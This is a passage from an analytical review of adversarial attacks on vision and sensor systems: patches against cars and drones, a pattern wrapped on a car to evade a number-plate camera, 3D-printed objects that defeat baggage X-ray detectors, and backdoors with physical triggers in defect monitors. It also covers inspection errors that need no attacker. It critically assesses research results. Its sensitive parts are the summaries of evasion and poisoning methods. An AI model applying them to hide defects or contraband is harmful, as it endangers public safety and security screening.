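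The original finding of no effect also has limits. With other published settings for the tracker and brakes, one of the unmodified attacks made the car fail to stop at the sign in 18% of runs on average. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians, also unmodified, led to collisions in about 47% of runs. The rest of the system removes some errors but not others, depending on details that an outsider rarely knows.

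### When the views fail together

The simulator kept or dropped each detection by a separate random draw at the measured rate. Like the calculation with 20 chances, this assumes that each frame is independent of the next. The assumption helps the defender against hiding attacks, because it spreads out the misses and leaves few long runs in which the tracker could lose the sign.

There are good reasons to doubt it. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same picture, with the same light, camera, model and any flaw in the print. Expectation over transformation makes the problem worse, because it looks for a pattern that works in every view the attacker can foresee. The remaining failures come mostly from things the attacker did not foresee, such as an unusual lens or a wet surface, and these will often spoil the whole approach.

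Suppose conditions suit the attacker on 80% of passes. On those passes the pattern hides the object with a probability of 99% at each chance, and on the rest the probability is 54%. The average is still 90%, but the object stays hidden for all 20 chances on 65% of passes, compared with 12% if the probability were 90% on every pass. The effect is reversed for a false sign. If the sign appears with a probability of 1% at each chance on 80% of passes and 46% on the rest, the average is 10%, but it appears at least once on 35% of passes, compared with 88% if the probability were 10% on every pass.

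The results from the commercial cars support the same conclusion. The two attacks that worked each hid the sign throughout three slow approaches, in which the car had about 60 chances to detect it. If the outcomes were independent, even an attack that worked 95% of the time would hide the sign all 60 times only about once in 20 attempts. Both patterns had published transfer rates below 50%. Either they suited this car far better than any model in the original papers, or the outcomes were closely correlated, and probably both.

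Researchers can also design an object to keep fooling a system as its view changes. In *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a patterned umbrella fools drones that follow a person. It makes the drone's software draw too small a box around its target, so the drone flies closer, as if the person were moving away. The drone then sees the umbrella from a shorter distance, and the researchers designed the pattern to work throughout the approach. It worked every time on a drone they had built, whose tracking model they knew. They also used it on three commercial drones without knowing their tracking models, in demonstrations that ended with the drones captured or crashed.

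A drone that photographs the same stretch of bridge 20 times is in a similar position to the car. It follows a planned route with one camera, at one distance, usually within a few minutes, and sends every picture to one model. If an attack hides a defect in 90% of photographs, and in all 20 of them on 65% of flights, the 20 photographs protect only as well as four independent ones. The chance of four independent photographs all missing the defect is 0.9⁴, also about 65%. An owner can find the share of flights that miss a defect only by flying whole routes over a test defect and counting how often every photograph misses it. More pictures from the same route would barely change that share. Coming back on another day, or using a different kind of sensor or a second model with different training, should help more, though none of these experiments measured by how much.

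The inspection software also needs some equivalent of the car's memory. If it judges every tile separately, as the bridge system described earlier does, somebody has to make sure that an alarm in one photograph leads an inspector to the same spot in the others. Following up on every single alarm means more false alarms. A model that wrongly flags 2% of clean photographs has a 33% chance of flagging a sound piece of concrete at least once in 20 independent photographs. Someone who wanted to waste inspectors' time could exploit this by faking cracks, which should be easier than hiding real ones because a fake has to fool the model in only one photograph rather than all of them.

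### Public demonstrations

The best-known test on a product before these studies came from the security company McAfee in 2020. Its researchers began with computed stickers that made a laboratory classifier misread speed signs. The stickers also worked on two 2016 Teslas with camera systems supplied by Mobileye. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time and found that one short strip of black tape was enough to make the car read 35 mph as 85. When the driver had switched on a particular cruise-control feature, the car began to speed up by itself, and the researchers braked long before it reached 85.

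Mobileye replied that it did not consider this an adversarial attack because the altered sign "can confuse a human eye", according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the tape. Who is right depends on whether a driver would still read 35, which nobody seems to have tested properly. The researchers found the weakness through an elaborate method, but the strip of tape itself took little computation, and somebody could have found the same weakness by luck.

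A 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera did not make the mistake, though McAfee describes its testing of that car as very limited. When the findings came out, neither Tesla nor Mobileye had told the researchers of any plan to fix the older system, which many cars on the road still used. Owners of inspection equipment could face the same situation if a supplier removes a weakness from new models but leaves it in those already installed.

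In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media drove a Toyota covered in a computed pattern past a number-plate camera made by Flock. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen's own claim that "We proved it was effective". Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that, in the video released since then, the camera still detected the car with its body wrapped and failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows as well. The article gives no success rate over repeated passes.

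Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes a more modest test of a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert. When the shirt was held up in front of a camera running YOLO, the box marked "person" disappeared. Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras at a Berlin underground station, but he can't say whether it works on them because the police don't reveal which software they use. Judging by the four cars, the shirt's success on a public model is weak evidence that it would work on the police cameras.

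### What is on record

People outside laboratories also try to defeat automated cameras. Schappert (2026), in *Fighting Flock*, reports that opponents of Flock's camera network are experimenting with methods from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns to protect privacy. People could have different motives for fooling tracking drones, since Xie and colleagues point out that the same umbrella could help a criminal escape the police or help someone being stalked catch the stalker's drone.

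None of these studies and news reports describes anyone using a computed physical pattern to cause a crash or to get a defect or weapon past inspection. The documented crimes use cruder methods, such as the masks and held-up photographs in the identity fraud that NIST describes. In 2020 McAfee considered whether an attacker could use its work to cause harm, and called the work "highly academic at this time."

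The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. A successful attack on an inspection raises no alarm, and if the defect later came to light, the owner would probably record it as an ordinary miss. A printed pattern is visible and has to stay on the object while the camera passes, so an operator who keeps the pictures of everything the system approved could look for one after an accident. If the system deletes those pictures, nobody could tell an attack from a mistake.

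## Experiments on baggage scanners, structural monitoring and defect detection

Researchers have attacked inspection systems far less often than road-sign and pedestrian detectors. The few published experiments cover baggage X-rays, vibration sensors, ultrasonic sensors on a metal plate and video of welding. In some, an object in front of a real sensor misled the model, while in others the researchers changed numbers in a file or tampered with the model's training. Many of the success rates are above 90%, but they mean little unless the reader knows which kind of attack produced them.

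### Printed objects in X-rayed bags

Ink hardly shows up in an X-ray scan, so Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, computed shapes for small 3D-printed objects that disrupt the detector when packed in a bag with a forbidden item. The objects take up less than 2% of the image. The researchers did not let them cover the forbidden item, because that would simply hide it.

To design the objects, the researchers had to predict how each one would look in a scan. Manufacturers keep secret how their scanners convert X-ray intensity to screen colour, so the team scanned test pieces of known thickness and fitted a curve to the colours. With this curve, they could calculate how a small change to an object would alter the image and, in turn, the detector's scores. They used a separate search procedure to choose where in the bag to place the objects.

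The first experiments used image files from a public collection of scans that contain knives and scissors. The table gives the mAP of four detectors, two of which (DOAM and LIM) were built for X-ray images. The last column gives each detector's average mAP on objects designed using the other three.

| Detector | Unaltered scans | Plain objects added | Objects designed for this detector | Objects designed for another detector |
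|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2 | 61.5 | 19.2 | 36.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 53.1 | 23.3 | 29.0 |
| DOAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 23.1 | 46.0 |
| LIM | 73.1 | 66.4 | 22.5 | 44.3 |

Plain objects lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points and designed ones by 42 to 53, so extra clutter explains only a small part of the drop. Objects designed for one detector kept, on average, about two thirds of their effect on another. But all four detectors are built on the same base network, VGG-16, and probably respond to many of the same patterns. A smuggler could not count on an object working as well against a vendor's private model.

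Scores fell less on a second collection, gathered from airport scanners, dropping from between 63 and 67 points to between 33 and 39. Large items were hardly affected, and average precision for laptops stayed above 94 for every detector. Average precision for non-metallic lighters was below 0.1 before any attack, so the detectors were already missing almost all of them.

The team then had the objects printed, packed them in boxes with everyday belongings borrowed from staff and students, and scanned the boxes on a commercial machine common at stations and airports. They could not use the vendor's detection software, which is a trade secret, so they trained three detectors on other scans from the machine. They had designed the objects using a version of DOAM. The test set had 80 images, and the figures are again mAP.

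| Condition | DOAM | LIM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91.4 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Simulated objects | 30.3 | 29.6 | 27.2 |
| Printed objects, where the method put them | 33.2 | 29.5 | 24.7 |
| Printed objects, slightly moved | 51.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| Printed objects, placed at random | 76.2 | 77.3 | 75.6 |

The attack lost almost none of its effectiveness when the objects were printed. The printed objects did worse than the simulated ones against DOAM, but as well or slightly better against the other two detectors. Liu, Guo and colleagues' statement that the physical attack was weaker is therefore true only of DOAM. The patches and decals described earlier often lost much more effectiveness when they were physically made, perhaps because they depended on light, colour and distance, which hardly vary inside a scanner.

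Position mattered far more. A slight shift or rotation removed about a third of the effect on DOAM, and random placement removed about three quarters. Bags tip, slide and get repacked on the way to a scanner, so the result for slightly moved objects is probably a better guide to a real attempt than the result for ideal placement. Even that result may overstate the attack's success, because the method assumes that the scanner sees the bag from above. A bag lying on its side would produce a different image, and a scanner that records a second angle would give the detector another chance.

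The physical test also lacks a control that the digital one had. Nobody scanned bags containing plain printed objects, so it is unclear how much of the 15 to 20 points lost with random placement came from the objects' design and how much from having something unfamiliar in the bag. The 80 images show only 16 printed objects, so they are less informative than 80 separate tests.

The team also published a larger set of real scans of 210 arrangements of belongings, first without printed objects and then with different numbers of them. On the 840 scans with printed objects, DOAM's mAP fell from 91.7 to between 73.0 and 27.5, depending on how many were in the box.

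### What a lower score means at a checkpoint

*X-Adv* overstates its result by describing it as a successful attack on a commercial X-ray security inspection system. The scanner was commercial, but the detectors that made the mistakes were the researchers' own, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about how the vendor's software would have performed.

Errors that wouldn't let a knife through also lower mAP, so a fall from 91 to 33 doesn't mean that the share of knives getting through rose by 58 percentage points. In the main version of the attack, any wrong label counts as a success. If a detector labels a utility knife as scissors, its mAP drops, but an officer still opens the bag. False alarms elsewhere in the image also lower mAP, and they make a search more likely.

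Liu, Guo and colleagues tested another version, on image files only, that tries to make the detector treat the item as background. It lowered DOAM's mAP to 38.8, compared with 23.1 for the main version, but it caused 1,632 misses in the test set of 1,776 images, compared with 1,274. It is therefore the more dangerous attack for airport security, despite its smaller effect on mAP. Both counts include detections with a confidence below 0.8 as misses, so a checkpoint with a lower threshold would miss fewer items.

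The researchers reported their findings to two X-ray inspection companies and an airport that uses the technology. They say a smuggler would still find it hard to get past a checkpoint because human inspectors also look at the bags, and they advised the airport to pay attention to how it uses inspectors. The added objects leave the knife visible, so an officer who views every image has a fair chance of spotting it, but several of the products described at the beginning are meant to reduce the number of images officers view.

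Little published work seems to have followed *X-Adv*. *CRaFT-XDet*, a baggage detector published in November 2026, still cites it as its example of a physical attack on this kind of system. So the direct physical evidence on baggage scanning still seems to come from one team and one type of scanner.

### Countermeasures that half worked

Liu, Guo and colleagues tried three defences. The simplest added plain coloured patches to half of the training pictures, so that the detector would learn to ignore small unfamiliar shapes. Another was adversarial training with attack objects. They tested these two on real scans.

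| Training of the detector | mAP, ordinary scans | mAP, scans with attack objects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 33.2 |
| With plain patches added | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| With attack objects added | 91.1 | 59.2 |

Neither defence reduced accuracy on ordinary bags by much, but neither recovered even half of the lost points. Protection also varied widely by category, which the average doesn't show. After adversarial training, the average precision under attack was 89 for one category of blade but only 17.5 for another, and a smuggler could exploit the weaker one. Training on a standard digital attack that alters the whole picture helped very little, so a vendor can't assume that protection against one kind of attack will work against another.

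The remaining defence was a separate classifier that tries to recognise pictures containing attack objects. The team trained it on objects made by an older method and tested it on their own. It classified between 57% and 77% of the pictures correctly, and the researchers concluded that it failed to generalise. But the area under its ROC curve was between 96.5% and 98.9%, which means that it gives a random attacked picture a higher score than a random clean one at least 96 times out of 100. Since it ranks pictures this well, its low accuracy is probably due to a badly placed threshold. Moving the threshold might raise the accuracy, although the defender would need some examples of the new attack to know where to put it.

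### A threat model for monitored structures

Structural health monitoring judges the condition of a bridge, aircraft or building from sensors fixed to it, often for years, whereas a baggage scanner examines each object for a few seconds. *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack* (Champneys, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes how someone might attack such a monitoring system and groups the possible attacks by where the attacker acts.

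| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker could do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the data | Feed false signals to sensors, add impostor sensors, eavesdrop | Physical access to the sensors or their connections |
| Storing the data | Copy training data and model files to prepare an attack | A break-in, physical or electronic |
| Running the model | Learn the model's internals, get around its safeguards | An insider, or someone who tricks or spies on one |

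They also separate attacks by what the attacker computes. An attacker may search for one altered signal that fools the model once, corrupt the training data so that the model itself is faulty, or look for a single rule that turns every incoming signal into a misleading one. Champneys and colleagues consider the rule the most dangerous because a monitoring system takes measurements continuously, so one false "healthy" reading achieves little if the next reading raises the alarm.

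An attacker can make a structural monitoring system miss real damage or report damage that isn't there. Missed damage may lead to a collapse. False alarms can be more serious than they look, because they send crews out needlessly and, after enough of them, the owner may stop trusting the system. An attacker who wants real damage ignored could therefore start by triggering false alarms.

A public authority that buys a monitoring system for a bridge needs to know how the system works, partly to protect itself against poor or malicious suppliers. But publishing the design gives attackers white-box access, which makes attacks easiest. Champneys and colleagues regard white-box attacks as the more realistic threat to structural monitoring, which is the opposite of the usual view of attacks on photographs. Their view is plausible if the attacker is an insider or the design is published, but less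 convincing if an outsider attacks a private system.

### Altered vibration signals

To demonstrate the threat, Champneys and colleagues used a public dataset from Los Alamos National Laboratory. It contains vibration measurements from a small three-storey test structure in 17 conditions. In the eight that count as damaged, a bumper between two storeys knocks against the structure as it shakes, and a smaller gap represents worse damage. The other nine count as undamaged, although some have extra mass or a much less stiff column to imitate the ordinary changes that a monitoring system has to ignore.

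A shaker at the base vibrated the structure, and sensors recorded the acceleration at each level. The researchers turned the recordings into frequency response curves, which show how strongly each storey vibrates at each frequency relative to the base. Each measurement became a list of 1,640 numbers, and a small neural network learned to assign it to one of the 17 conditions. The network classified 98.6% of 500 unseen tests correctly. It missed no damage, but it raised two false alarms and confused one degree of damage with another five times.

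For the white-box attack, they trained another network to rewrite the measurements. It first learned to reproduce each list of numbers unchanged. It then learned to make the classifier wrong while keeping the changes small, by minimising

J = C + λ·D

where C is large when the classifier does not give the attacker's chosen answer, D is the mean squared difference between the original and altered numbers, and λ sets how much the difference counts. They set λ to 1. The attacker's chosen answer was "normal" for every damaged structure and "severely damaged" for every undamaged one.

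The classifier misjudged the altered measurements in 499 of the 500 tests. It reported every undamaged case as damaged and recognised only one of the damaged cases. The network that altered the measurements had never been trained on these tests, so it had learned a way of altering measurements that also worked on new cases.

An adversarial example is supposed to leave a person's judgement unchanged, which is hard to check here because nobody can see a crack in a list of accelerations. Champneys and colleagues instead compared the original and altered response curves by eye, since a trained engineer can roughly read a structure's natural frequencies and damping from them. The curves altered to fake damage were almost indistinguishable from the originals, but those altered to hide damage differed noticeably in how much they fluctuated. In this test, the more dangerous error was therefore harder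 to disguise. The researchers made these judgements themselves and did not ask other engineers to pick out the altered curves.

The linear arithmetic from the theory may explain why the changes to the vibration data were visible. The attacker's advantage over random noise is about 40-fold for an input of 1,640 numbers, compared with 388-fold for a colour photograph, so an attacker has to make larger changes to vibration data to get the same result.

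In the black-box attack, the attacker had labelled examples of the data and could see the classifier's outputs, but not its internals. The researchers compressed each measurement to ten numbers and searched for a transformation of these numbers that would mislead the classifier. The classifier was wrong in almost every case, but the altered curves looked more like the attacker's chosen condition than the true one. An engineer shown such a curve would probably make the same mistake, so the curve is closer to a forged record than to an adversarial example. Altering one measurement at a time gave more convincing curves, and the researchers selected the best from a large group.

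The search also needed many queries. It ran ten times, each with 100 candidate transformations and 100 rounds, so it tried about 100,000 transformations, each on many measurements. Champneys and colleagues write that a black-box attack is realistic only if it uses few queries, and cite an argument that a limit on queries easily defeats attacks that need many thousands. By that standard, their attack would work only for someone with a private copy of the classifier.

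The attack was digital. The researchers changed the data after collection, without shaking a structure or tampering with a sensor. A physical version would be much harder. Each curve compares a storey with the base, so the effect of shaking the whole structure harder would largely cancel out. The attacker would have to change the vibration by different amounts at different levels and frequencies, or replace the sensor signals with false ones. But someone who can replace the signals could more easily replay an old recording of the healthy structure, which requires no knowledge of the model.

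Later work on monitoring has also mostly used data rather than physical objects. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024) treat the result as evidence of a serious weakness and study how to make such models more robust. *Human threats in AI-driven asset management systems* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to a model that judges a bridge from the vibrations caused by traffic, and presents methods of attack and defence.

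In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021) reduced vibration recordings from machine bearings to 12 summary numbers, such as the average strength and the highest peak, and altered those numbers. The attack was built on a surrogate network and tested on seven other kinds of model. One model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.96 to 0.52. Another's fell from 1 to 0.83, while the most resistant model's stayed at 0.99.

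Most of the errors behind these drops were false alarms rather than missed faults. Under a slightly weaker version of the attack, the model that fell to 0.83 labelled 498 of 658 healthy recordings as faulty, but only 3 of 3,693 faulty recordings as healthy. The attack was designed to cause any error, whereas a saboteur who wanted to hide faults would try to make the model miss them. Still, an owner who saw only the score would have misjudged the danger.

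The altered numbers may also not match any possible vibration. One of the 12, the crest factor, is the peak divided by the average strength. An attack that changes these three numbers independently can make them inconsistent, which a simple check might catch.

### A backdoor in a monitored plate

A backdoor attack introduces a fault into the model during training, whereas the earlier attacks in this section look for inputs that an untampered model gets wrong. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data, each with a false label and a chosen signal, called the trigger. The model learns to detect defects, but also to output "no defect" when the trigger is present.

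CEA-List's *SHM*, a 2026 announcement from a French research institute, describes a backdoor whose trigger is a real object. The team fixed piezoelectric sensors, which convert vibration into electrical signals and back, to a metal plate. A defect changes the waves travelling through the plate, and a neural network used the sensors' signals to estimate the defect's position and size. The researchers poisoned the network during training. When they placed an object on the plate, the network failed to report a real defect in more than 80% of the physical trials. When they instead added a trigger to the data, the rate was above 90%.

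The training works by minimising two errors together:

error on ordinary measurements + γ × error on measurements with the trigger

The first part of the training objective uses each defect's real size as the correct answer, while the second uses a false size of zero, chosen by the attacker, for images that contain the trigger. The weight γ sets how strongly the second part influences training. The model can learn both because the trigger never appears in ordinary data, so the two parts hardly conflict.

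Unlike fooling a properly trained model, this attack requires access to the training data or the trained model. The trigger can be an everyday object with no optimised design, because the attacker adapts the model to the object. Acceptance tests won't reveal the problem unless they happen to include the trigger. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how easily an object could fool a properly trained monitoring system. It matters to an owner who buys a model from a supplier, or trains one on data that a contractor collected.

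The team's slides from a Paris workshop in September 2025, *Deceiving Defect Detection*, give more detail and report a less impressive result. The dataset contained 1,810 simulated and 272 measured images. An attack counted as a success if the estimated radius of the defect fell below 1 millimetre, the size below which nobody would intervene. Triggers added to the data succeeded 98.2% of the time if they were always the same and 85.7% if they varied. The physical object succeeded only 51.8% of the time, and the team concludes that such a backdoor is easy to plant digitally but difficult to plant physically.

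Physical triggers can work less well than digital ones, partly because a real object disturbs the waves and so also changes the signal from the defect, whereas a digital trigger leaves the rest of the data unchanged. With photographs, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that backdoors work far less well when the trigger's appearance or position differs from the one used in training, as it usually does when a camera captures a real trigger.

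By June 2026 the physical success rate had risen from 51.8% to over 80%. CEA-List doesn't explain the improvement or give the number of trials, and the team was still preparing a full paper. All three percentages in the slides are consistent with a test set of 56 images. If so, the true rate behind the 51.8% figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 39% to 64%, and the later figure may be similarly uncertain.

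The experiment also lacked a control that tested the same object on an unpoisoned model, so it does not show how much the backdoor added. Some small defects may have fallen below the 1-millimetre threshold without any attack, because the unpoisoned model's estimates of the radius were off by 1.51 millimetres on average. The object might also have caused errors in an unpoisoned model simply by scattering the waves.

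The poisoning also made the model less accurate on ordinary data, raising its average error in the radius from 1.51 to 2.06 millimetres. An owner might notice this by comparing the model with a clean one, but would have nothing to compare it with if they received only the poisoned model.

*Cyber-kinetic attacks using Artificial Intelligence*, a report in the European Union's CORDIS research database, covers the project that paid for the work. It describes a public demonstration in which the poisoned model suppressed alarms. After defensive retraining, the model detected the defects again. The report gives no success rates for this.

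### Cracks, rails and welds

The closest work to an attack on crack inspection is another backdoor. In *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues filmed laser welding of thin steel sheets, pulling some until the weld cracked. The network they trained to label each video frame as cracked or sound was right 99.26% of the time. But a program that never reported a crack would be right about 95% of the time, because only about 200 of a video's 4,000 frames show one.

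The trigger was a patch of light, chosen because stray light is common in a welding shop. The attack was digital: the metal and the cracks were real, but the researchers added the light to the frames with software. They needed to alter 2% of the training frames if they could also change the labels, but 40% if the labels had to stay correct so that a person checking the data would find nothing wrong. In the best settings, both versions hid the cracks in more than 94% of the cracked frames, while accuracy on ordinary frames stayed at about 99%. With the light in other places, the success rate fell to between 46% and 86%, depending on the position and the version.

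A rate per frame is again a poor guide to whether the system detects a crack in the weld. In the published example, the two poisoned models raised the alarm at frames 1,532 and 1,521 without the added light, and at frames 1,654 and 1,653 with it. The camera recorded 778 frames a second, so the attack delayed the alarm by about 0.16 seconds, during which the laser moved less than 3 millimetres. That delay could matter to a system that adjusts the laser as it welds, but an inspector checking the finished weld for cracks would still get an alarm. The published percentages also fit a test set with just 175 cracked frames, about as many as a single crack produces, so the 94% figure may come from one weld.

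Cui, Zheng and colleagues simulated rain, snow and fog in pictures of railway track and developed black-box attacks on the detection models in *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances* (2025). In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Rail Detection* (2025), the same group points to a lack of attack and defence tests on real track-defect data.

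Searches found no physical attack on a model trained without tampering to inspect cracks, rails, welds or manufactured surfaces. There is also none to report for power lines or turbine blades. Each experiment in this section lacks at least one part of such a test.

| Study | Did it look for structural or machine defects? | Was the altered object real? | Was the model honestly trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
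| Liu, Guo and colleagues | No, forbidden items | Yes | Yes |
| Champneys and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Habibollahi Najaf Abadi | Yes | No | Yes |
| CEA-List | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huo and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Evidence from other fields only partly fills the gap, and it is mixed. Clothing designed to hide people worked about as well in front of a thermal camera as on the computer. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett and colleagues placed printed patches in a desert and found them "entirely ineffective" against detectors that look down from the air. A drone inspecting a bridge flies close enough to record a patch in fine detail, so its situation may be more like that of the thermal camera.

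Testing whether a printed pattern can hide a crack from an inspection system trained without tampering would not be especially difficult. A team would need cracked specimens, a working inspection system's camera and software, a pattern designed to fool the system, and a plain pattern of the same size. Photographing each specimen bare and with each pattern, without covering the crack, would show how many more cracks the system misses because of the design. Until somebody does this, claims that a pattern could or could not hide a crack from such a system rest on theory and on experiments with other objects.

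## Inspection errors that need no attacker

Nobody has documented a computed pattern hiding a defect from a working inspection system, but ordinary misses are easy to find. Li and colleagues' bridge classifier missed about a third of the cracked tiles in its test without any attack. Most of the known danger would therefore remain without attackers. How much this counts against learned inspection depends on how many defects human inspectors miss, and they also miss many.

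### New surfaces, new cameras, new bridges

A crack classifier learns which patterns went with the label "crack" in its training pictures. At another site, something other than a crack may produce those patterns, or real cracks may look different. "Distribution shift" is the engineering term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

Some shifts cause false alarms because stains, shadows, painted lines and the joints between slabs can be long, thin and dark, like a crack. *CERBERUS* (2025) describes a detector that raised false alarms at seams, at shadows and where a wall met foliage, and that missed some real cracks.

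Other shifts can make a model miss cracks. Paint can cover a fine crack, and moss can fill one. Rain can also hide a crack by reducing its contrast. Suppose dry concrete has a brightness of 150 and a crack in it has a brightness of 110. If rain darkens the concrete to 115 but doesn't change the crack, the contrast falls from 40 to 5, and a model trained only on dry concrete may miss the crack.

Shadows can also distort measurements. *Robust Perspective Correction for Real-World Crack Evolution Tracking* (2025) reports a test in which a crack's measured area was 36% larger, and its measured length 14% larger, in a picture with a moving shadow than in one with even daylight. The camera angle also differed, so the shadow may not explain the whole increase.

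A new camera, or a pilot who flies further from the bridge, changes how many pixels a crack covers. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, give the resolution in pixels per millimetre as

r = 1 / (θ·d)

where θ is the angle that one pixel covers, in radians, and d is the distance in millimetres. With θ = 0.000125 and a distance of 3 metres, a millimetre of steel covers 2.7 pixels. At 6 metres it covers 1.3. Their detector found more cracks at higher resolution, so its performance can change between two flights with the same software.

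A model that judges a bridge's condition from its vibrations will receive different data from almost every new bridge. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) points out that two bridges rarely share an identical design, and that National Highways, which runs England's main roads, was responsible for 9,392 bridges in 2020. For a simple beam, the natural frequency is inversely proportional to the square of the span, so a 10% longer span lowers it by 17%. Damage that reduces stiffness also lowers the frequency. A model trained on the shorter bridge could therefore report an undamaged longer one as damaged.

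Weather and new equipment can affect every picture from a site in the same way, so the misses come in clusters, even though no attacker has searched for the most harmful pattern.

### How far scores fall on another dataset

*CrackSegFlow* (2026) reports tests of a segmentation model trained separately on each of five public crack datasets. Its average intersection over union was 47.5% on test pictures from the training dataset and 28.2% on pictures from another dataset. This measure is the number of pixels that both the model and the human label mark as crack, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. The table gives the scores for three of the five datasets.

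| Test pictures | How the pictures were taken | Model trained on the same dataset | Models trained on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRACK500 | Handheld phones | 58.1% | 31.0–40.0% |
| CrackTree260 | Ordinary camera, visible light | 38.2% | 10.3–31.2% |
| CrackLS315 | Line camera, laser light | 36.0% | 10.3–27.9% |

Part of the drop comes from the labels. CrackTree260 and CrackLS315 label each crack with a line one pixel wide, while other datasets mark its full width. A model that followed every crack perfectly but drew it ten pixels wide would score only 10% on the thin labels. That is about the same as the worst result in the table, which came from a model trained on the 118 pictures in CFD. That model also broke cracks into fragments and missed others, so width can't fully explain its score. *Rethinking Efficient Crack Segmentation with Task-Aligned Structural-Directional Modeling*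 (2026) also lists labelling among the things that vary between crack datasets, along with the cracks, the background and the image quality.

A small amount of information about the new dataset recovered much of the loss. *CrackSegFlow* measured the shapes of cracks in a tenth of that dataset's training labels, generated artificial pictures with similar cracks, and trained new models on those pictures. The average score on other datasets rose from 28.2% to 41.3%. The artificial pictures imitated the surfaces of the old dataset, so the gain suggests that crack shape and labelled width caused much of the drop. Some of the gain may come from having more training pictures, since adding artificial ones also raised scores on the original datasets by 5.4 points.

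These scores don't measure how often a model misses a crack. A model can mark a crack too thickly and still send an inspector to the right place, or score well on average and miss the one crack that matters. But the scores do show that a result from one site is a poor forecast for another. The ranking of models can also change, so the model with the best score on roads may be a bad choice for stone bridges. *Coarse-to-fine crack cue for robust crack detection* (2025) reports that the model CrackFormer did well on two datasets but significantly worse on stone, which has a smoother texture than a road, while two other models performed better after the change.

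### Wrong labels

A test score also depends on the people who labelled the pictures. SDNET2018 is a public set of about 56,000 pictures of concrete bridge decks, walls and pavements. Kamada, Iwasaki and Ichimura (2020), in *An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection*, trained a network whose answers differed from the labels on 214 of 6,273 test pictures. Experts in concrete cracks examined those 214 pictures and judged that about half were mislabelled.

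That is roughly 107 pictures, or 1.7% of the test set, so a classifier that agreed with the experts on every picture would score about 98.3%. After a further adjustment, the network scored between 99.4% and 99.7% on the three kinds of structure. It disagreed with only about 26 labels, so it must have reproduced at least 80 or so of the wrong ones. The adjustment makes the network follow the label whether it is right or wrong, as Kamada and colleagues acknowledge, so at this level a higher score can mean a worse crack detector.

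The experts looked only at pictures the network had got "wrong", so the result does not mean that half of SDNET2018 is mislabelled. They also applied the Japanese standard for concrete cracks. In its strictest category for durability, a crack up to 0.1 millimetres wide needs no repair, while SDNET2018 includes cracks as narrow as 0.06 millimetres. Some of the errors may therefore be disagreements about which cracks count. These still matter to an owner, because a model trained on pictures carefully labelled to one country's standard can raise false alarms or miss cracks under another's.

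Kamada and colleagues call the mislabelled pictures adversarial examples. Nobody altered them to fool a model, so they are ordinary label errors.

### Confidence scores

If a model's confidence were reliable, an owner could accept its confident answers and send the rest to an inspector. In *Attack-inspired Calibration Loss for Calibrating Crack Recognition* (AAAI 2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues tested whether crack classifiers are reliable enough for this. They sorted each model's answers into 15 groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. For five published crack classifiers, the average gap was 9 to 10 percentage points on SDNET2018 and 6 to 7 on BRIDGE2024, a new set of drone photographs.

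Cracks of irregular size and shape led to low confidence in correct answers, and rough background texture led to high confidence in wrong ones. An inspector who reviewed only the low-confidence pictures would waste time on correct answers and miss the high-confidence errors.

Chen and colleagues then used an attack to measure how easily the network's answers could be changed. For each picture, they counted how many small attack steps on the network's internal representation it took to change the answer. Answers that changed after few steps were more often wrong to begin with. The team then added a training penalty that pushes the network towards higher average confidence for groups of pictures whose answers are harder to change. With this penalty, the average gap fell to about 2 points on BRIDGE2024 but was still 7 to 8 points on SDNET2018.

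It is hard to tell whether this affected the number of missed cracks, because the published results are inconsistent. Accuracy is a weighted average of the shares of cracked and sound pictures that a model classifies correctly, so it must lie between the two. In most rows it is higher than both, so at least one of the three columns must be wrong or measure something else.

### Damage that works like an attack

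In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), Irshad, Lee and colleagues made adversarial examples out of cracks, rust, dirt and peeling paint. They trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged road signs. A program then searched the kinds of wear the generator could produce for one that made a sign classifier fail. It succeeded on average 91.4% of the time on one dataset and 93.3% on another, with eight classifiers tested on each. These rates are for image files. The team also printed an altered speed limit sign and published photographs of it that the classifier got wrong, but gave no success rate for the photographs.

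People found the wear fairly convincing. Thirty-two volunteers rated its realism at an average of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.17 for photographs of real signs and about 2 or less for signs altered with laser beams or shadows.

If twenty years of weather gave a sign the same rust pattern that an attacker had computed to fool a classifier, the classifier would receive the same picture in both cases. Only the attacker's sign would be an adversarial example, because the term depends on intent, which a photograph can't show. An investigator who traced a missed defect to a worn surface might be unable to tell whether anyone had caused the wear deliberately.

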